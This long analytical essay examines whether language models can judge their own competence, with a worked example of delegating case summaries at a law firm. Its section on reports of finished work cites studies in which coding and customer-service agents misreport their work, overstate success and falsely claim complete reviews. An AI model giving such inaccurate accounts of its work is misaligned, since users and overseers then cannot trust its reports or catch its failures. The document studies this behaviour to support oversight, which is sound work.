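*EAIR* (2026) tested a task closer to the paralegal's work. Copies of one model took different roles in reviewing a software contract worth $180,000 a year, and three of them bid for the job by stating how capable they were. The researchers compared each bid with how well that copy did when it reviewed the contract alone. The copy in the role of a commercial specialist overstated its capability by 0.148 on average, while the generalist was almost exactly right (−0.001). Since the copies were the same model, the difference must come largely from the roles, much as personas changed the confidence of the older chatbots. The researchers did not ask any lawyers which copy they would have chosen.

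There appears to be no study of legal, medical or office work in which specialists predict which tasks a model will complete and the researchers compare those predictions with the model's own. The nearest equivalent comes from science. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, took 405 questions from recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asked for the result of each. Fifteen models answered:

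- OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 235B, and DeepSeek v3

Scientists, 75% of whom had doctorates, answered questions from their own specialities. Models and scientists also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence, the question's difficulty, and its feasibility, meaning whether one could predict the result without running the experiment.

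The scientists answered about 20% of the questions correctly and the models 14% to 26%, but the scientists were much better at judging when they were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of the feasibility or confidence they reported.

The scientists' ratings predicted the models' performance better than the models' own ratings did, so for these tasks a specialist would have been a better judge than the model of whether to trust the model's answer. Models were more accurate on questions the scientists had rated feasible than on those they had rated difficult.

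The 80% figure applies to at most about a fifth of the scientists' answers, if accuracy was at least 5% in every category and 20% overall. Question format may also explain part of the pattern. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, where guessing alone succeeds a quarter to a third of the time, and 28% asked for a number, where models did worst. A scientist who rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible than numerical ones would have been right for a reason that has little to do with science.

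## What a model's self-report is based on

A paralegal who is asked whether she can summarise a case file can think back to files she has summarised before, but a language model usually has no such record. Developers train it to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer, and neither requires it to keep track of how often it succeeds. It will still state a chance of success if asked, and most models do somewhat better than guessing at predicting which tasks they will complete.

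When a model rates its own competence, it may be repeating claims about AI from its training text, judging how hard the task looks, drawing on its own internal processing, or following a habit of sounding modest or confident. Experiments can partly distinguish these possibilities.

### Beliefs about AI from training text

A model's training text predates the model, so anything it contains about AI describes earlier and usually weaker systems. A model could therefore underrate current AI. It could also repeat published opinion on which jobs AI will affect.

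If self-reports come from such general beliefs, they should match other models' behavior about as well as the model's own. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by comparing predictions with how often each of twelve models showed a given behavior, such as giving in to pushback. The table shows the average correlations.

| What the predicting model saw | Its answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
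|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The last column has an advantage because averaging removes noise. But the result is much the same for individual models. When they could see the test questions, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

One of the evaluations tested which exam subjects a model does well in. Models largely do badly in the same subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. A good general idea of which subjects are hard for AI would have been almost enough for a model to predict its own results. But when models had only a description to go on, their predictions about themselves correlated with their scores at just 0.06. When they could see the questions, the correlation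 was 0.43, compared with 0.40 when they answered about AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, but this is a conjecture because they did not vary the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

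Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked for the origin of the stock sentences in which chatbots deny being conscious. These sentences were almost absent from the trillions of words that models first learn from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers later use to turn a model into an assistant. If statements about competence have a similar origin, a company's choice of dialogues could shape them more than everything the model has read about AI. However, the study tested only very small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

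Neither study measured beliefs about competence. A direct test would train otherwise identical models, some on text that describes AI as good at legal work and others on text that describes it as bad, then have them all rate the same legal tasks. Exposure ratings fell when Mouchel and colleagues added news and research to the prompt. If outdated pessimism about AI had been lowering the ratings, the added information should have raised them, so the fall is mild evidence against that explanation. But the same prompt also had a stricter labelling rule, which may have hidden a rise.

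### How hard the task looks

A model could also predict its own success fairly well just by recognising tasks that are hard for anyone. *Beyond Confidence* tested whether self-reports contain any information beyond this general difficulty. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated their confidence, effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10. They also rated themselves on three emotional scales, which predicted little.

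Models' ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than their confidence ratings did. On average, the AUROC of a model's best scale was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than that of its confidence scale. One likely reason is that 37.3% of all confidence ratings were 10 out of 10, so confidence could not distinguish between those answers. Only 6.0% of effort ratings were at the corresponding end of the scale.

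The researchers then controlled for Claude Opus 4.7's ratings of how easy each question is for language models ($o_L$) and for college graduates ($o_H$). With $r$ as the self-rating, they fitted

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 o_L + b_2 o_H + b_3 r)}}$$

If $b_3$ is clearly different from zero, the self-rating contains information that Opus's ratings lack. On the easier set of tasks, this was true of confidence, effort and ability for most models. On the harder set, effort remained significant for only six of the twelve models when the formula included difficulty for humans. Confidence also remained significant for six when the only control was difficulty for language models. Ability remained significant for most models under every control.

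This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because Opus's ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Suppose that success depends only on how easy a question is in general, and that Opus and the model under test both judge this with independent errors. If each one's ratings correlate at 0.7 with true easiness, and easiness correlates at 0.5 with success, then each set of ratings correlates at 0.35 with success and at 0.49 with the other set. After controlling for Opus's rating, the correlation between the self-rating and success is

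$$\frac{0.35 - 0.49 \times 0.35}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.49^2)(1 - 0.35^2)}} \approx 0.22$$

The self-rating still predicts success, even though the model is assumed to have no information about itself. The rating is only a second opinion on the same question. *Beyond Confidence* acknowledges that ratings from a single model may not reflect true difficulty.

Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones for the same tasks, though this relationship was weaker on hard tasks. Effort ratings therefore do not depend on the task alone. However, the models agreed more closely on how to rank the tasks by effort than by any other scale, as one would expect if the ratings mostly reflected general difficulty. All the competence scales worked better in fields where task difficulty varied more.

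A model may rate a task as easier than it is because the task is familiar. Kale proposes in *Mirage of Mastery* that models mistake remembered solutions for an ability to reason, and so overrate themselves on similar problems in science and mathematics. For the same reason, a model that has seen many summaries of famous rulings might be overconfident when a paralegal asks it to summarize an unpublished one.

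### Whether a model can predict its own responses

A language model can't run itself in advance to see what it would answer. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict their own responses. In one test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it had to identify which words on another list it had named. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

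In another test, models predicted whether they would answer various harmless and dangerous requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Most models erred mainly by predicting that they would refuse requests they then answered.

In the test most relevant to competence, each model sorted 250 groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself. A question the model got wrong counted as harder than one it got right. If it got both right or both wrong, the question with the longer answer counted as harder. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%, while guessing would yield 50%. Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts without reasoning (68.3% versus 68.7%), even though they answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% versus 80.1%).

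These scores are weak evidence of whether models can predict success. If a model with 88.2% accuracy makes errors at random, only 2 × 0.882 × 0.118 = 21% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. In the other 79%, the length of the answers determines the order. A model could be good at recognising questions it will get wrong and still score poorly because it can't predict how long its answers will be.

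Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a record of their own past behaviour, which raised the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same record, so the models had no advantage in interpreting it.

### What a probe can find

A model may still contain information about its chances that does not reach its written answer. As it processes a prompt, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from them. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, as follows:

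1. The model solves mathematics problems step by step, and people or another model mark its final answers as right or wrong.
2. For each problem, the researchers record one layer's 4,096 activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
3. The probe learns from 10,000 problems, half of which the model got right, to predict success from the activations.
4. The researchers test the probe on 1,000 other problems.

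For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the problem's text alone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Problems | Llama: probe | Llama: text only | Mistral: probe | Mistral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mathematical olympiads | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

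The probe did better than BERT in every case, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 points, so much of what it predicted could be inferred from the problem's wording alone. Llama and Mistral are also more capable than BERT, so the probe may have done better only because their activations contain a better estimate of how hard the problem is for anyone.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated the two kinds of difficulty using competition problems with known student results. They trained one probe to predict difficulty for students and another to predict the model's own success rate. The table shows how well each probe ranked new problems (Spearman correlation).

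| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The model's own success | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models' activations thus contain a clearer signal of what students find hard than of what the model itself will get wrong. Part of the difference is probably noise, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem from only five attempts, while the student ratings come from large numbers of people. But at every level of reasoning, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, so the activations do contain some information specific to the model.

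That information becomes harder to extract as the model reasons more, perhaps because the result depends more on steps the model has yet to take. On other mathematics tests, a simple probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest level of reasoning to 0.64 at the highest. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, which suggests that some of the information remained in a more complicated form.

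A probe can succeed even if the model does not use this information when it states its confidence. The probe learned what the activations mean from thousands of marked answers, and ordinary training may never teach the model to put the same information into words. Some evidence suggests that models can use this kind of information. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, finds that recent frontier models have some ability to assess their confidence in their knowledge and act on it, though this ability varies between factual and reasoning questions.

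Training a model to report on itself can also change the behaviour it is reporting on. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Habits of answering

Some differences in self-reports may be unrelated to ability. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models a psychological questionnaire that measures self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope with challenges. Its ten statements are each rated from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (exactly true), so totals run from 10 to 40. Models completed it either without a task or after answering three mathematics questions, answering three questions about social situations,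 or summarising three texts.

| | No task | After mathematics | After social questions | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| Average of all ten models | 22.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.1 |

When the researchers repeated the questionnaire under the same conditions, 95% of the ratings stayed the same, but stable ratings do not necessarily reflect ability. All ten models answered every mathematics and social question correctly, yet their questionnaire totals after the mathematics questions ranged from 18 to 31. There were only three easy questions of each kind, and the models did not differ in accuracy, so the self-reports had no differences to track. The summaries did vary in quality, and Grok 4, which had the highest total, was one of only two models to miss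 details in a text other than the difficult medical note.

The models' average scores are well below the human average of about 29.6, but this doesn't mean that the models underrate their competence at work. They gave almost the lowest possible rating to a statement about getting what one wants when others object, and developers may well train assistants not to claim this. But they gave high ratings to the statement that they "can usually find several solutions" to a problem. Models with lower scores also tended to explain their scores by pointing out that they are not human.

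Some scores changed under mild pressure. Gemma 3 27B cut its total from 21 to 10 after three follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?", although it had received no new information about its work.

### Missing information or missing ability

A model asked to summarise a case file it hasn't been given cannot do the task, however good it is at summarising. If it reports this as a lack of ability, it will seem to underrate itself. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) looked for this confusion in five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote tasks it considered feasible or infeasible for itself and gave a reason for each infeasible one. In a separate step, it attempted or declined each of 800 of these tasks, giving a reason whenever it declined.

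The most consistent model gave the same verdict and reason both times for only 80% of the tasks. For three of the five models, the most common mismatch was between missing or incoherent context and the model's own limits, which accounted for 31% to 53% of mismatched reasons.

Part of this may come from how the researchers grouped the reasons. They counted "illogical or ill-formed" tasks among those beyond the model's abilities, although no one can do an illogical task. The same three models most often confused the reasons "incoherent context" and "illogical or ill-formed", which mean nearly the same thing. The study is therefore limited evidence that models mistake missing information for missing ability.

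It also reports that models were overconfident about their functional limits but too cautious about context. Let $O$ be the share of supposedly feasible tasks that a model later declined, and $C$ the share of supposedly infeasible tasks that it later attempted. The measure is

$$\text{balance} = \frac{O - C}{\max(O, C)}$$

The average balance was 0.90 for functional limits and −0.35 for context. A high value does not mean frequent overconfidence, because a model that declined 2% of the tasks it had called feasible and attempted none of those it had called infeasible would get a balance of 1. Since nobody checked the quality of the attempts, the measure shows whether a model contradicts itself but not which verdict was right.

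### Overrating its own work and underrating AI elsewhere

Coding agents overestimated their success by more than 30 percentage points, while most model graders scored other models' work lower than workers did. These results come from different models and tasks, so they do not show that any one model does both. But several of the influences described above could lead a model to do both.

Blandfort and Pawar showed that a model predicts higher exam scores when the question asks about "you" than when it asks about AI agents in general. Outdated training text may also lower what models expect of AI in general, though this is still a conjecture. Together, the two effects would make models rate themselves above AI in general. But self-favouritism explained little of the overconfidence found in coding agents.

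If a model's estimates were compressed towards the middle, it would also overrate itself on hard tasks and underrate AI on easy ones. But compression cannot be the whole explanation here. Before starting work, the coding agents put their chances of success at 64% to 99%, rather than around 50%, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted only 3% of the answers, while workers accepted 61%.

The form of the question probably matters more. An agent reviewing its own patch estimates whether the patch works, whereas a grader with a nine-point scale has to decide whether an answer needs any edits. Experiments show that wording and context can change a model's ratings substantially. For example, Qwen3-30B's self-efficacy score rose from 10 to 30 after three mathematics questions. The difference in questions may explain why agents are confident and graders are harsh, but this is a conjecture, because no experiment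 described here asked the same model both questions about the same work.

Missing information could widen the gap between a model's rating of AI in general across a whole occupation and its estimate for its own task. A model about to summarise a case file has the file in its prompt, while a model rating an O\*NET statement about legal documents has only the statement. If the missing file lowers the rating, adding a typical file to the prompt should raise the model's rating of AI in general and leave its estimate for its own task unchanged.

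## Deciding what to delegate on a model's word

A supervising lawyer can give a case summary to a model or leave it with the paralegal. Let $G$ be what she gains if the model's summary is good and $L$ what she loses if it is bad, both compared with having the paralegal write it. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, delegating is worth $pG - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

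The cut-off is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, as in the contract experiment, and 90% if the loss from a bad summary is nine times the gain from a good one.

The rule requires the true probability of success, which can be far from a model's estimate. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate and achieved 35%. If a success gains as much as a failure loses ($G = L = 1$), someone who delegates all these tasks based on its predictions expects an average of 0.73 − 0.27 = +0.46 per task but gets 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30.

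The 35% success rate may be too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark used here, are broken, for example because their tests reject correct solutions. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and all 35 successes were among the other 70, the success rate on sound tasks would be 50%. The user would then break even, which is still far short of the expected profit.

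The gains and losses from delegating also depend on who decides. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives an example in which a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and an AI system at 65%, but the AI costs almost nothing to run. Delegating can benefit the worker, who saves effort, but harm the institution, which has more at stake when the work fails. A law firm that lets each paralegal decide what to delegate may therefore see more delegation than it wants.

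### What recalibration can and cannot fix

Platt scaling corrects new predictions with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fitted to past outcomes:

$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $\hat{p}$ is the corrected one. The correction can work very well on average. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it cut the calibration error of four frontier models by a factor of 5 to 11. It hardly changed the ranking of the predictions, because any correction with a positive $a$ preserves their order.

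GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, so nearly all its corrected probabilities would be close to 35%. Because that is below the cut-off of 50%, the user would delegate almost nothing. This would avoid the loss of 0.30 per task but also give up the 35 tasks in every hundred that the model would have completed.

The number of those the user can recover depends on discrimination. The table assumes that the model succeeds at 35% of tasks, that $G = L = 1$, that the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, and that the user has found the best cut-off.

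| AUROC | Tasks delegated, out of 100 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 0.80 | 27 | 9.9 |
| 0.90 | 32 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 35 | 35.0 |

An AUROC of 0.58 is better than chance, but on these terms it is worth almost nothing. If the model succeeded 80% of the time, however, delegating everything would earn 60 per hundred tasks without any prediction.

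### Adding the cost of a human check

The lawyer can also have someone check the model's work. Suppose that a check costs $C$ and catches every failure, and that a failure caught in time costs nothing more. Delegating with a check is then worth $pG - C$. This is better than not delegating if $p > C/G$, and better than accepting the work unchecked if

$$p < 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If $G = L = 1$ and each check subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, she should keep tasks with a chance of success below 20%, check those between 20% and 80%, and accept the rest unchecked. For the agent that succeeds 35% of the time, checking every patch would turn the loss of 0.30 into a gain of 0.15. But if the reviewer misses three failures in ten, the result is a small loss: 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.65 − 0.2 = −0.045.

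*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same upper cut-off and tests whether models apply it when they decide for themselves whether to ask a person. Eight models predicted outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then chose to act on the prediction or hand the case over. The prompt stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or hand over when this figure was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was about 91%. Models' cut-offs were not predicted by how accurate they seemed to believe they were.

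The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as asking, so a model should act only if its chance of being right is at least 75%. With this information, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 75.8% of the time, up from 64.7%, and 87.1% of the time when it also reasoned for longer. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, stating this ratio made little difference (62.0% and 63.9%) unless it reasoned first (78.8%). It seems safer to have the model state a probability and to apply the cut-off outside the model, where the user can see and change it.

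Delegating on a model's stated probabilities works only if they vary with its success. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on simulated workflows. Their average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95, and it was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions. For four of the five, confidence still predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77. Yet the best rule the researchers found using confidence alone left every model's original decisions unchanged, so confidence that ranks cases modestly well may still not change any decisions.

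### Why a correction may not carry over

A correction records how often one model was right when its stated confidence was 90% on one mix of tasks. If the tasks become harder and the model's stated confidence stays at 90%, the correction is wrong.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, had eleven open models of up to 14 billion parameters answer school science questions and questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets, regardless of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got 87.9% of the science questions right but only 69.2% of the others.

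Shen chose confidence cut-offs that kept errors below 20% on the science questions and applied them to the other set. All five models tested this way exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Correcting the confidence separately for each set helped one model a lot, but Llama-3.1-8B still exceeded the limit by about 30 points because its confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

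A correction fitted to one model does not suit another. Among the cases where a one-parameter correction was feasible, the average calibration error was 0.157 with a single correction for everything, 0.155 with one for each set of questions, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and question set. Changing the prompt's wording mattered less in Shen's test, where three models remained about as overconfident as before. But telling coding agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates, so a correction fitted to ordinary reviews could make those estimates too low.

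Corrections to models' self-ratings can quickly become outdated as new models are released. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A correction fitted at the start of that period could lead a user not to delegate work that the newer model would usually do well.

### Predicting failure and preventing it

A user who expects an agent to fail can intervene while it is still working. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show that this can do harm even when the predictions are good. They trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

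On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of questions correctly on its own and 38% when the system undid its actions. GLM-4.7 stayed at about 70%. The most damaging interventions came in the first two steps. An agent that was about to give a correct answer would abandon it, switch to an unnecessary search, and trigger further interventions.

Whether intervening pays depends on three rates. Let $f$ be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, $r$ the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

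$$f r - (1-f)\,d$$

which is positive only if

$$f > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The critic's accuracy is not one of the three. A more accurate critic can reduce $d$ by raising fewer false alarms, but it cannot make an agent use a warning well. In tests by Vasudev and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly with no intervention, 51% when the critic decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but random. They estimate that even perfect predictions would have raised the three agents' success rates by only 4 to 8 points. Letting an agent finish two attempts and always picking the better one would have added 7 to 11.

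One paper recommends measuring three rates in a pilot before deployment: how often the model fails, how often intervening rescues a failure, and how often it disrupts a success. On 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, and intervening rescued about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervening helps overall only if the model fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82% of the time, so the pilot predicted a benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, intervening with warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

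The prediction was right, but a pilot this small leaves little margin for error. A rescue rate of 12% is about five of 45 failed tasks. With half as many rescues, the threshold would have been 90% and the prediction would have been harm. Vasudev and colleagues also warn that rates measured on one kind of task probably do not apply to another.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, find a similar problem with handing work to someone more capable. They replayed simulated household tasks from the same point, making a different choice each time. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases. In another 48%, giving up was best because the task was already beyond rescue. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

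Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on what happened after a handover instead of on whether the agent failed. On 300 new tasks, it handed 35% to GPT-5.4, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. A controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48%, and the overall success rate was 37%. The advantage was small on mathematics and question-answering tasks, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer.

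The right response also depends on why a run is failing. A second attempt helps if the model could do the task but went wrong this time, a stronger model helps if the first was too weak, and a task that defeats every model should go to a person. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested whether programs that read a coding agent's steps can distinguish these cases. The programs predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92, and adding the programs' predictions did not improve it. The programs had mostly learned which tasks are hard and which models are weak, so their predictions do not show when a second attempt would succeed.

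### Reports of finished work

Users often have no stated probability to go on, only a message that the work is done, and that message can be wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 20,574 real programming sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 22.6% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Objections became less common over time, but the share that involved misreporting grew.

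Those figures miss every false report that the developer did not notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 435 work reports from a random sample of sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, the most common type was overstated success. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of agent time.

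Most such claims are not severe. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from the same public collection. It counts a case as severe only if the agent blatantly misled the user or the false claim had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The 37.2% figure includes any unsupported claim, even in a report on otherwise sound work.

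False reports can also hide poor work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* planted defects in the files that agents had to review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either made this false claim or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

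Agents may falsely claim success less often when someone else can check the result. In the simulated customer service tasks of *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks they failed. The rate was 3% for failed telephone company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service. Only this setting allowed such checks, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

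Asking a second model whether the work is finished is of limited help. In the same study, none of five model judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on the customer service tasks, largely because confident closing messages swayed their verdicts. Simple programs trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks. A stronger model with precise instructions may do better. Yang, He and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim with the agent's record, using a list of typical discrepancies. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims.

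### Self-reports as a first filter

The argument for using self-reports is that they take very little effort to collect and sometimes help. In Shen's study, Qwen2.5-14B got 21.5% of the misconception questions wrong. With a confidence cut-off fitted to 200 earlier questions, it answered 43.6% of them on its own, got 14.2% of those wrong, and left the rest to a person. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier systems for marking school answers that sent low-confidence cases to human markers and had no serious errors left on roughly half the test data. Those systems appear to have used internal signals instead of a confidence stated in words.

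An agent is probably more reliable when it admits failure than when it claims success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents built or improved other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. With only 21 reports, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as 13%, but it seems sensible to send work straight to a person when the agent reports that it is incomplete or has failed.

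Early warnings can also save computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarted unpromising runs, which cut the text agents generated by 15% to 20% but also interrupted 5% of the good runs. Such systems use separately trained predictors, so their savings are only indirect evidence of how much an agent's own estimate could save.

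A filter based on self-reports removes only the failures a model reports. The Qwen3.7-plus agent never reported a failure, so the filter would have removed none of its failures. Self-reports are also less useful when a model has a reason to misreport. Low confidence can therefore justify extra checking, but users should not drop a check because of high confidence until they have measured how often confident work succeeds.

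### A checking procedure

The following procedure measures this for one model, one prompt and one type of task, such as case summaries from a firm's own files. Its numbers are a reasonable starting point, not an established standard.

1. **Set the cost of errors first.** If a bad summary costs four times what a good one saves, the rule requires a success rate above 80%. The firm should write down what counts as a bad summary before anyone sees the results.
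2. **Sample tasks at random from real work.** Take 200 recent files, including long and unusual ones. Have the model state its chance of success before it starts and again when it has finished, then let it do every task, even those it expects to fail. Otherwise nobody learns whether its doubts were justified.
3. **Use experts who would have to rely on the result.** For case summaries, these are lawyers or senior paralegals in the same area of law. They need the full file, and they should not see the model's confidence or its report. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, engineers likewise formed their own judgment of each task before they saw the automated analysis.
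4. **Get two ratings per summary, and a third if they disagree.** If each expert is right 82% of the time, as the agreement between GDPval's experts suggests, and they make errors independently, the majority of three is right 91% of the time. Calling in the third expert only for disagreements gives the same verdicts with 2.3 ratings per summary on average.
5. **Choose the cut-off on these 200 files and test it on new ones.** Continue until the experts have rated 100 new summaries that the cut-off would accept.
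6. **Validate the success rate of the accepted work.** An AUROC or an average calibration error does not show whether the accepted summaries are good enough. With 100 of them, at most 13 failures are compatible with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 20%. With 50, the limit is 5.
7. **Compare the filter with simpler rules.** Calculate the average gain per file from the filter, from delegating everything, from checking everything, and from delegating only short files. If the filter does not do better than these, the self-report adds nothing.

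Expert errors make the test stricter than it looks. If 10% of the accepted summaries are bad and the majority verdict is right 91% of the time, the experts will reject about 17% of those summaries. Asking each expert to point to the specific fault in the file should reduce false rejections, and including a few summaries with planted errors would show how many real faults the experts miss.

The whole procedure requires nearly 700 ratings, or about 170 hours if each takes fifteen minutes. That effort is worthwhile for a task the firm will delegate thousands of times, but for occasional work, checking every summary takes less time. After the test, experts should keep rating a small random share of the accepted work, and the firm should repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the type of file changes. If the firm also plans to interrupt the model midway, it needs a separate pilot that runs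 the same tasks with and without the interruption.
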